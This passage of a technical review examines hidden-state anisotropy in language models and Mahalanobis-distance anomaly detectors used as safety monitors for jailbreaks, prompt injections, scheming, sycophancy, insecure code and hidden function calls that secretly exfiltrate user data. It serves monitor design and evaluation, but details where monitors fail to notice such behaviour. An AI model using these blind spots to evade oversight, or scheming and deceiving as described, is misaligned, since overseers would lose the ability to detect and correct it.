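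### Measurements on current models

Anisotropy in a network's middle layers is a poor predictor of anisotropy at the end. In all 21 models that Holmström and colleagues measured, the mean cosine exceeded 0.85 at middle depth. In most of the model families, including Qwen3, it then dropped sharply over the final two layers. GPT-2's token-type averages instead became more anisotropic, with their ratio $r$ falling from about 0.8 in the middle layers (a cosine of 0.61) to 0.30 at the end. This matches the growing unevenness near the output that Adibi and colleagues found with a different measure.

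Cosine similarity also depends on whether the compared states come from the same prompt or from different ones. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last token's state across different prompts, at every layer except the final one. The mean cosine was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in Pythia, and it changed little from layer to layer. An earlier study that compared tokens within a single prompt had found that cosines rise through Llama's layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* attributes the difference to tokens in the same prompt influencing each other. A monitor that compares separate conversations needs the figure for separate prompts.

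Models trained on code can have very strong offsets. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that the cosine between random pairs was high even at each model's most isotropic layer, at 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the length of the mean input embedding in six models. It was 21.99 in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, 2.18 in the small model SmolLM2-135M, and between 0.19 and 0.35 in the other four. Leaving out SmolLM2, Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as having about 60 times as much anisotropy as the next model.

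But a long mean vector shows a strong offset only if the individual vectors are not much longer. The mean cosine between GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings was 0.05, compared with 0.45 in SmolLM2 and 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B. If the embeddings have similar lengths, a cosine of 0.05 means that they deviate from their mean by more than four times its length. GPT-OSS-120B is therefore an outlier in the scale of its embeddings rather than their alignment. The result also doesn't describe the model's final hidden states, because dozens of attention and feed-forward steps come between the embeddings and those states.

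Training settings affect these measures too. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that larger batches (more examples per training step) consistently raised effective rank, another count of the directions in use. Weaker weight decay, which lets a model's weights grow larger, lowered it substantially. Neither change had a consistent effect on performance. A new version of a model could therefore have a different geometry without being noticeably better or worse.

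### The dispute over causes

Gao and colleagues proposed an early explanation based on rare tokens and the training loss in 2019, and Biś and colleagues developed it in 2021. Training raises the predicted probability of the token that came next and lowers that of every other token. For a token $i$ that did not come next, a simple training step changes its row in the unembedding matrix by an amount proportional to $-p_i h$, where $p_i$ is its predicted probability and $h$ is the final hidden state. Since a rare token almost never comes next, nearly every step pushes its row away from the current state. If the states share even a slight offset, these pushes accumulate in one direction and the rows of rare tokens drift together. Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the mean left the vectors almost perfectly isotropic.

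Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that rare tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Character-level and byte-level language models should avoid the problem of rare tokens, but their mean cosines were often even higher than those of models that predict words or word pieces. Speech models had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image transformers were anisotropic in at least some layers, though two had low cosines. Most of the convolutional image networks tested were close to isotropic.

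Godey and colleagues suggest that the cause is the attention step. Attention takes the dot product of the current token's query vector with each available token's key vector, and it can focus sharply on a few tokens only if some of these products are much larger than others. When they added one shared vector to all the inputs of an untrained block, attention became sharper. Across checkpoints saved during BERT's training, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line while attention grew sharper.

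The link between offset and sharpness is weaker than the growing dot products suggest. An offset shared by all the keys adds the same amount to each of a query's scores, which the softmax cancels out when it computes the attention weights. An offset in the queries can sharpen attention, because it magnifies differences between keys. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause is also uncertain, since training may favor sharp attention for other reasons and produce the offset as a side effect.

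Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, offer the large Pythia models as a counterexample. These models have isotropic embedding spaces, even though they are transformers with ordinary self-attention, trained to predict the next token. Machina and Mercer conclude that the models optimize their final LayerNorm for isotropy. They also found that anisotropic models do not develop during training in the way earlier theories predicted.

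This result seems to conflict with the mean cosine of 0.8 that *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports for Pythia. But that study excluded the last layer, so both results could be correct if the final normalization removes an offset that earlier layers contain. LayerNorm can remove the offset through its learned bias. RMSNorm usually has no bias, so it can only shrink the coordinates in which the offset is large. In a model like Pythia, a monitor might measure a strong offset before the final normalization and almost none after it.

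Attention does not seem to be necessary for anisotropy either. Mamba is a language model that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared these summaries for ten unrelated sentences and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999. The model's ordinary token outputs, averaged over each sentence, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.453. The paper's hypothesis is that the same weights drive the summary in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

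A more recent theory fits unequal variance better than it fits a shared offset. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, propose that training amplifies directions in which the states already vary. During training, they extracted the main directions of a model's activations and compared them with the gradients, which determine how the weights change. The gradients were more concentrated in these directions than in an equal number of control directions. Amplification would produce this pattern, but the result does not prove that amplification causes the uneven spread.

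The same researchers found that the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between late checkpoints than those of rare tokens. The correlation between movement and log frequency was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, which generate text. It was much weaker in EuroBERT, which fills in masked words, at −0.2 in one size and 0.1 in another. So token frequency still has some role, at least in models that generate text.

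No single known cause explains all of these results, and there may not be one, since an offset and unequal variance are different properties. The Pythia counterexample is the most useful result for monitoring because it means that an operator cannot infer a model's final-layer geometry just from knowing that it is a transformer.

### Effects on monitors and other measurements

A simple monitor might compare each new state with the average state of known jailbreaks, using cosine similarity. A shared offset squeezes its scores into a narrow range. If $c$ is the cosine between two deviations from the mean, and the deviations are perpendicular to the mean and equally long, then the cosine between the full states is

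$$\frac{1 + r^2 c}{1 + r^2} .$$

When $r$ is 0.3, deviations in exactly opposite directions give a cosine of 0.83, unrelated deviations give 0.92, and identical ones give 1. When $r$ is 0.1, the cosine ranges only from 0.98 to 1. Numbers in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are about 0.004 apart just below 1, so a monitor that stored its scores in this format would have only about six different values in that range.

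If all deviations have the same length, the squeeze does not change the order of the scores, so a monitor can have a good AUROC even when a plausible threshold such as 0.8 fails to separate the classes. If the lengths differ, the raw cosine depends on both the direction and the length of each deviation, so the order can change too.

The standard remedy is centering, or subtracting the mean of the reference data from every state before computing cosines. A Mahalanobis distance includes this step, and its covariance scaling also corrects for unequal variance. Centering alone does not correct for unequal variance or remove other irrelevant influences. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* found that, even after centering, a programming language's similarity to English closely tracked the average length of its code samples, with rank correlations of up to 0.88 in CodeLlama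 and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. A monitor built on centered cosines could similarly respond to a prompt's length instead of its content.

Unequal variance causes problems for methods that compress the states first. Holmström and colleagues tested four measures of how similarly a model represents different languages. One of them keeps the principal components that cover 98% of the variance, fits a Gaussian to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own language's. This measure gave high scores to models such as Qwen3-8B, for which compression left only two dimensions.

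The researchers then trained probes to identify which of ten languages a state came from. In the layers with high scores, probes on the retained components did no better than chance, while probes on the discarded components were 96 to 99% accurate. The languages looked alike because the method had removed the information about language. A safety monitor that keeps only the directions with the most variance could lose its signal in the same way, because those directions are not necessarily the ones relevant to harm.

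Another of the four measures, centered kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities between sentences in one language with the pattern in another. Its scores fell between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models and barely correlated with how well skills learned in English carried over to other languages. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the shared direction of the cone. But their formula first subtracts each coordinate's mean, which removes a shared offset, so a few high-variance directions are a likelier cause.

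The most reliable of the four measures used each token's nearest neighbors in the full state and had a correlation of 0.90. Centering changed its scores by only 0.003 on average. The two model families with the best transfer between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic, so anisotropy did not make the models themselves worse.

### Departure from the cone as a warning

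If ordinary states lie in a narrow cone, a state outside it may indicate a problem. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, used this idea to decide when a model should say "I don't know". They expected states to be close to the usual direction for questions within a model's knowledge and further from it for unfamiliar ones.

The method first splits a set of reference questions by whether the model answered correctly, then computes the mean state of each group after every attention step and every feed-forward step. For each token of a new answer, it measures the angles between the token's states and both sets of means. It also measures how much each layer's feed-forward step contributes to the state and how far the state turns in that layer. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of these features from those of correct answers,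 and separately from those of incorrect answers. A small classifier combines the two distances with the model's own confidence.

Xu and colleagues use a threshold on the resulting uncertainty score to decide whether the model answers a question. They set the threshold by counting scores on held-out questions, much as an operator can set a monitor's false positive rate. The share of the model's answers that are correct is then calculated the same way as the share of a monitor's flags that are correct. Suppose a model would get half of all questions right, and the threshold lets it answer 60% of all questions, including 80% of those it would get right. Then about 67% of its answers are correct. Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on this share, but they treat accuracy on the held-out questions as exact, so the bound is only approximate when the sample is small.

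Across six datasets, the method averaged 75% accuracy on the questions answered, the highest of the methods compared. With Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.71 on school mathematics problems to 0.86 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It beat the best competing score on every dataset, by 0.16 on TruthfulQA but only 0.01 on a commonsense test. The main comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its classifier was trained on labeled answers, while the competing scores had no such calibration.

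These results are only modest evidence for the cone. When Xu and colleagues scrambled one signal at a time, performance dropped by a similar amount each time, so the angles helped about as much as the other signals. The method also reads every layer, and the results do not show how well the final layer would do alone. The researchers defined "outside the usual distribution" as the questions that the model got wrong. Their method therefore learns from labels to tell right answers from wrong ones, as a probe does, and is not an anomaly detector.

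A wrong answer is also different from a harmful or dishonest one. Correct instructions for making a weapon could get a low uncertainty score, and so could a fluent false answer from a model that has learned the correct one.

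## Mahalanobis distance as a measure of how unusual a state is

Many anomaly detectors use the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual a hidden state is. They use it because hidden states are spread unevenly, which makes straight-line distance from the mean a poor guide.

### The formula and the procedure

If $\mu$ is the mean of the reference states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance of a state $h$ is

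$$M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)} .$$

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

$$M(h)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} ,$$

where $y_i$ is how far $h$ lies from the mean along principal component $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference states along that component.

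Suppose the states have only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The point (10, 0) is ten units from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{10^2/100} = 1$. The point (0, 1) is only one unit from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{1^2/0.01} = 10$. Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks the second point as more unusual, even though it is closer to the mean in a straight line.

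To build a detector, an operator does the following:

1. Run the model on safe conversations and save one state from each, always at the same layer and token position and on the same side of the final normalization.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of these states.
3. Regularize the covariance matrix, for example by adding a small constant to every variance, so that it has a stable inverse.
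4. Score a separate set of safe conversations and choose a threshold that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed.
5. Score each new conversation and flag it if its distance is above the threshold.

Scoring is cheap. With 4,096 dimensions, the main cost is about 17 million multiplications, while Llama-3.1-8B needs roughly 8 billion to process one token.

### The link to Gaussian density

A Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ has the density

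$$p(h) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} M(h)^2\right) .$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} M(h)^2 + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| .$$

The last two terms are the same for every state, so ranking states by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian.

### Why typical distances are close to the square root of the dimension

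Feng and colleagues mention that typical distances in their detectors range from 50 to 100. One of their guard models, built on Gemma 2 9B, has 3,584-dimensional states, and the square root of 3,584 is about 60. Under a Gaussian, distances would also be close to $\sqrt{d}$, but this agreement does not by itself show that the Gaussian fits well.

They are no such sign, because the squared distances of the fitting data average exactly $d$ whatever their distribution. For $n$ reference states $h_1, \dots, h_n$,

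$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h_j-\mu) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j-\mu)(h_j-\mu)^\top\right) = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\right) = d .$$

The first step works because a single number equals its trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and moving the first factor of a product to the end leaves the trace unchanged. The average inside the brackets is the covariance matrix, so it cancels with its inverse.

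For example, the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 are far from normally distributed, but their squared Mahalanobis distances still average 1, which is the dimension. The values have a mean of 1 and a variance of 3, so their squared distances are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 3.

### When every state has the same distance

After RMSNorm and the learned scaling, every final hidden state lies on an ellipsoid. We can write such a state as $h = \Gamma\hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the normalized vector, with squared length $d$, and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of the scaling factors. Suppose that ordinary states fill the ellipsoid uniformly, in the sense that their vectors $\hat{x}$ are spread evenly over the sphere. Their mean is then zero. By symmetry, the total variance of $d$ divides equally among the $d$ directions, so the covariance matrix of $\hat{x}$ is the identity and that of $h$ is $\Gamma^2$. The squared distance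 of any state is

$$M(h)^2 = \hat{x}^\top \Gamma\,\Gamma^{-2}\,\Gamma\,\hat{x} = |\hat{x}|^2 = d .$$

Normalization also puts states from jailbreaks and lies on the same ellipsoid, so every conversation would get exactly the same score and the detector would be useless.

A Mahalanobis detector on normalized states therefore works only if ordinary states occupy part of the ellipsoid and leave the rest mostly empty. The detector relies on the same anisotropy that distorts cosine similarities.

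Suppose instead that ordinary vectors $\hat{x}$ have mean zero and 4,096 dimensions, with 99% of their variance spread evenly over 1,000 directions and 1% spread evenly over the other 3,096. A typical ordinary state still has a distance of 64. A state of the same length with equal components in all 4,096 directions has a distance of about 484, because its components in the 3,096 low-variance directions are much larger than usual. But a state of that length confined to the 1,000 main directions has a distance of only about 32. Having no component in the low-variance directions is very abnormal, but a detector that flags only large distances would miss this state because its distance is smaller than that of nearly every ordinary state.

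### From image classifiers to language models

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described the distance in 1936. Lee, Lee and colleagues turned it into a popular anomaly detector for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They computed a mean for each class of image and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. A new image's score was its distance from the nearest class mean.

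Lee and colleagues justified using Gaussians by noting that if the features of each class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has the softmax form that a classifier's last layer computes. They concluded that a trained classifier's features might be Gaussian too. This is weak support, because other distributions lead to the same softmax form. They also showed that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output. In a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the basic detector separated these photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939. Combining scores from all layers and slightly altering each input raised the AUROC to 0.991.

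Kamoi and Kobayashi thought the shared covariance was an implausible assumption and investigated why the method worked anyway. In a similar network, the nine principal components with the most variance classified images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512 components. The other 503 reached only 20.5%, where chance was 10%. But those 503 detected anomalies better than the top nine, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared to 0.881, and slightly better than the full set. Anomalous images stood out in directions where ordinary images hardly varied. A single mean for all classes also worked as well as separate class means, which helps with language models because safe conversations don't fall into clear classes.

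Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the method to transformers that classify requests to a digital assistant. They used RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to detect unsupported requests on a dataset with 150 kinds of supported ones. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for a score based on the classifier's confidence. Unsupported requests stood out mainly in the low-variance components, but only after the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on the supported requests. The detector performed poorly on requests similar to supported ones. For example, it accepted a request to read a friend's text message when the assistant could only send messages.

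Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a single Gaussian to token states from ordinary English sentences, without dividing them into classes. They used it to score pairs of nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not. With RoBERTa, the unacceptable sentence scored higher in 83% of pairs. Grammatical errors raised the scores. Implausible content, such as a customer serving a waitress, did not reliably raise them at any layer, so a sentence can seem odd to a reader and still have ordinary hidden states.

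A more recent test used models that generate text. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first group and tested them on hard questions with names from both. The detectors beat chance on average, but none worked for every model and task. With Llama, the average AUROC was below 0.8 on every task except arithmetic.

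The original version of this test had only one name in each group. When the researchers expanded each group to 16 names and tested on names not used in fitting, the Mahalanobis detector for Mistral improved on only one task and often did much worse. Some of its earlier success probably came from detecting an unfamiliar name rather than a faulty method of answering.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

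The covariance matrix of 4,096-dimensional states has $4{,}096 \times 4{,}097 / 2$, or about 8.4 million, free entries. If an operator has 4,096 or fewer reference states, the estimated variance in at least one direction is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. LayerNorm causes the same problem however many reference states there are, because it removes all variation in one direction.

Having more examples than dimensions makes the covariance matrix invertible, but the inverse can still be inaccurate. With 8,192 Gaussian states, the estimated variance along any one direction chosen in advance is typically off by only about 1.6%. However, the principal components with the lowest estimated variances are the directions in which this sample happened to vary least, so their estimates are too low. If the true variance were 1 in all 4,096 directions, random matrix theory predicts estimates from about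 0.09 to 2.9. The formula divides by these estimates, so a deviation along the lowest component would count almost 12 times as much as it should toward the squared distance.

These errors make new safe states look more unusual than the states used for fitting. For $n$ Gaussian states, the average squared distance of a new state from the same source is about

$$\frac{d}{1 - d/n} .$$

With 8,192 reference states in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared distance of new safe states is about 8,200, which corresponds to a distance of 91 instead of 64. With 40,960 reference states, the average is still about 4,550, and roughly 99% of new safe states would exceed 4,310, the chi-squared threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

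Setting the threshold on separate safe conversations corrects for this inflation. An operator with too few examples to set some aside can use each one both to fit the covariance matrix and to set the threshold. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, had only 200 clean examples. To set their threshold, they left out one example at a time, refitted the covariance matrix used in their final score, and scored the omitted example.

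Li and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving once they had fitted on about 1,000 sentences. They used every token, and the sentences averaged 15 tokens each, so they had about 15,000 states in 768 dimensions, or roughly 20 per dimension. A monitor that takes one state per conversation would need about 80,000 conversations to reach the same ratio in 4,096 dimensions. This is only a rough guide, since tokens from the same sentence are not independent and other tasks may need more or less data.

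### Simpler covariance estimates

Shrinkage pulls the estimated variances toward a common value. *TrajGuard*, the jailbreak monitor, adds the same constant to every variance. The Ledoit–Wolf method averages the estimated covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, using a weight calculated from the data. Both prevent the smallest variances from dominating the score, but too much shrinkage also removes the detector's sensitivity to low-variance directions. In the two-dimensional example, adding 0.01 to both variances reduces the distance of (0, 1) from 10 to about 7.1. Adding 1 to both gives (10, 0) and (0, 1) the same distance, 0.995.

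A diagonal covariance matrix contains the variance of each coordinate but not the correlations between them, so it needs only 4,096 numbers but cannot detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, −1) breaks this pattern and has a distance of 14.1 under the full covariance matrix, but only 1.4 under the diagonal one. In Li and colleagues' test, the full matrix was 83.0% accurate, the diagonal one 75.5%, and a single variance for all coordinates 75.2%, so almost all the improvement over a single variance came from including correlations.

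Min and colleagues combine the two kinds of matrix. At each layer, they use a diagonal matrix to score how much the state has changed since the previous layer. This gives 28 to 48 scores, depending on the model, and 200 examples are enough to fit a full covariance matrix to these scores with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

Another option is to keep only some of the principal components. The components with the most variance are the easiest to estimate, but they were less useful for detection in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. Podolskiy and colleagues dropped them, which worked about as well as the full distance and was more stable when they varied the amount of training data. Using a single mean for all classes was also more stable.

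Li and colleagues also tried replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture. Accuracy rose to 84.9% with eight Gaussians but was 82.7% with sixteen, so the extra complexity helped little.

Removing differences in length may help more when the vectors are not already normalized. *Mahalanobis++* compared detectors on 44 image classifiers, with thresholds set to flag 5% of normal images. Scaling the vectors to equal length before fitting the detector reduced the average share of anomalous images missed from 42.5% to 34.9%. One reason is that very plain images, such as a solid block of color, often produced short vectors, which the original detector scored as normal. A detector that reads a language model's states before the final normalization could have the same weakness.

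### Distances to safe and unsafe references

An operator who has labeled unsafe examples can fit two reference distributions instead of one, but what the monitor detects depends on how it combines the two distances. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes a mean for safe inputs, a mean for unsafe inputs and a shared covariance matrix. It flags an input as unfamiliar if its distance from the nearer mean is too large. *TrajGuard* subtracts the squared distance to the malicious reference from the squared distance to the benign one, so a high score means a state resembles known malicious examples more than benign ones.

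Suppose states have one dimension and a standard deviation of 1, with the safe mean at 0 and the unsafe mean at 4. A state at 4 is familiar under the first rule because its distance from the nearer mean is 0, but it scores $16 - 0 = 16$ under the second, which is strongly unsafe. A state at −10 is highly unfamiliar under the first rule because it is 10 away from the nearer mean. Under the second, it scores $100 - 196 = -96$, which is even safer than the −16 at the safe mean. The second rule could therefore miss a new kind of attack that produces such a state.

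A third approach, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data. Ren and colleagues proposed it in 2021 to detect anomalies that closely resemble normal data. On the 44 image classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*, it missed 41.8% of anomalous images, hardly fewer than the ordinary distance. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version in early experiments and dropped it because it did worse than the ordinary distance.

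If the safe and unsafe references share a covariance matrix, the difference between their squared distances simplifies to

$$M_{\text{safe}}(h)^2 - M_{\text{unsafe}}(h)^2 = 2\,(\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}})^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant} .$$

The quadratic terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, so this monitor is a linear probe. *TrajGuard* fits a separate covariance matrix to each class, so its boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved, but it still relies on labels, as a probe does.

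## Whether unusual generations are the unsafe ones

A Mahalanobis detector finds unusual states, but an operator wants to find unsafe generations. The detector is useful only if three things are true:

1. Unsafe generations differ from the reference data. If they don't, no anomaly detector can find them.
2. The difference shows in the states that the detector reads, and it is large compared with the ordinary variation among safe conversations. Otherwise the detector misses generations that a person would easily recognize as unusual.
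3. Harmless novelty is rare, or the operator can add examples of it to the reference data. Otherwise most alarms are false.

### A benchmark of held-out failures

The most direct test is MOOD, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues. Existing guard models are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their large safety training datasets may already contain those failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took user prompts from a public dataset, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and labeled the replies safe or unsafe according to another model's ratings.

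They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of failure they had kept out of this set: jailbreaks, lies about missing or failed functions, hidden function calls, insecure code, scheming, extreme sycophancy, and replies that try to control the user. In one hidden function call, the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant answers correctly after secretly emailing the user's data to someone. To check that the training data excluded these failures, the researchers had a language model look for each failure's defining feature in the training and test conversations. It found the feature in at least 92.8% of each test set and at most 7.8% of the training data, and most of the training matches were the checking model's errors.

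The distance detector uses the final layer of the guard model, a trained classifier, so MOOD tests whether a conversation is unusual in that classifier's representation, not whether a chatbot's own final hidden states reveal its misbehavior. The paper calls the guard model's states "final-hidden-layer activations", which could mean the states before or after the final normalization. The detector's Gaussian describes only safe conversations, but the detector still benefits indirectly from labels because the guard model was trained on unsafe ones too.

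Feng and colleagues added the weighted distance to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and set the threshold at a 1% false positive rate. They also tried a detector based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They fine-tuned a model on safe conversations and averaged its perplexity over all the tokens of each new conversation.

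With guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 38.8% for the guard model alone, 44.8% with the distance added, and 45.7% with both detectors. These averages include an eighth test set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which each monitor caught about 91%. On the seven held-out failures, the averages were 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
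|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden function calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lies about functions | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

Jailbreaks and scheming account for about 60% of the improvement from adding the distance. The monitor still missed more than 90% of both kinds of function-call deception and nearly all the insecure code.

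The improvement was also smaller at a stricter threshold. Adding the distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at 0.5%. (The table with these figures gives 43.1% at a 1% rate instead of 44.8%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) A busy service needs a false positive rate far below 0.5%, and the trend suggests that the distance would add little there.

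### Unsafe generations that look ordinary

The same attack can be unusual in one product and ordinary in another. Min and colleagues showed this with layerwise convergence fingerprinting, their monitor that measures how much the hidden state changes from each layer to the next. It takes these measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and compares them with those from a small set of clean examples.

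One of their tests used prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model processes. The researchers took 100 emails and 100 programming questions and added either a harmless distraction, such as an instruction to reply in a cipher, or an instruction containing malicious code. The monitor flagged every distraction in all four models tested. It also flagged all the malicious code in emails. In programming questions, where code is normal, it caught 43% of the malicious code with Llama-3-8B, 88% with Qwen2.5-7B, 91% with Gemma-2-9B and 100% with Qwen2.5-14B. The false positive rate was between 13% and 19%.

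With three of the four models, a request for a cipher was easier to detect than malicious code. In one Llama-3 example, the original programming question scored 4.24, below the threshold of 5.57. Adding an instruction to open a remote command line lowered the score to 3.65, and a lower score means a more ordinary prompt.

Wrong answers can also come from ordinary-looking states. Min and colleagues applied the monitor to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, using other questions from the same set as the reference. Its AUROC for separating wrongly answered questions from correctly answered ones was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 for Gemma-2-9B, all close to chance. The researchers suggest that these errors arise while the model is generating its answer, after the monitor has taken its reading. The errors are not necessarily lies, so the result does not show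 whether a monitor can detect when a model knowingly says something false.

### Differences that the distance misses

Insecure code was supposed to be one of the most unfamiliar test sets in MOOD, but adding the distance barely helped. To investigate, Feng and colleagues plotted principal components of the states of another guard model, built on Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations mostly fell along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell near the same line, while insecure code and function-call deception lay far from it.

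In absolute terms, the distance improved recall least on the three test sets far from the line, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points each, compared with 22 points on jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues report that it helped most with the test sets furthest from the line, but this is true only of relative gains. Recall on insecure code, for example, rose from 0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative increase.

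The researchers attribute the weak results to the fact that a model can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training task. For example, a guard model trained to separate friendly replies from hostile ones has to represent hostility in its last state, but it doesn't have to represent whether a piece of code has a security flaw. If two replies differ only in that flaw, their states may be almost identical, and then no distance measure can separate them.

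Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that, for classifiers in general, detectors based on internal features wrongly treat distance in feature space as difference from the training data. They found that this causes errors that larger models and more data do not remove.

The perplexity detector has a different weakness. Because it averages over tokens, it is more likely to miss a false claim about a function call, which affects only a few tokens, than flattery that runs through a whole sycophantic reply.

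A model can also process two kinds of input differently without producing a large distance. Min and colleagues tested their monitor on 100 harmful requests worded plainly, without a jailbreak. With Llama-3-8B, it flagged 27% of them, compared with 13% of harmless prompts, and had an AUROC of 0.647. LLMScan, a classifier trained on labeled examples, had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same requests. This shows that Llama-3 handles harmful requests differently in ways that the distance mostly misses. It does not prove that the hidden states contain the missing information, because LLMScan measures how the model's computation changes when a layer is skipped or a token is replaced. With Qwen2.5-14B, the gap was much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.937 for the monitor and 0.981 for LLMScan.

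### Larger guard models and broader training

If small models lose important distinctions, larger ones might keep them. In MOOD, average recall for the guard model with the distance rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 34.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 38.4% at 7 billion and 43.6% at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it rose from 32.9% at 2 billion to 44.8% at 9 billion, then fell to 43.0% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size. (All these averages include the familiar test set.)

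The smallest Qwen guard model with both detectors reached 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. Feng and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection can help more than a twentyfold increase in model size. In the Gemma family, however, the smallest guard model with both detectors reached 34.8%, less than the 38.8% of the 9-billion-parameter model alone. Increasing model size also helped little with the hardest failures. Even with the distance added, the largest model in each family caught at most 5.2% of either kind of function-call deception or of insecure code.

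Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on the original data plus six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each failure in turn. Average recall on the omitted failure was 51.8% without any anomaly detector, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model combined with the distance. Recall was 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden function calls, but only 1.9% on insecure code.

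Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve function calls. The improvement is still useful to an operator, because a new failure may resemble an old one. On this evidence, labeled examples of related failures help more than an anomaly detector, though neither helps much with a failure as different as insecure code.

### Models trained to misbehave on a cue

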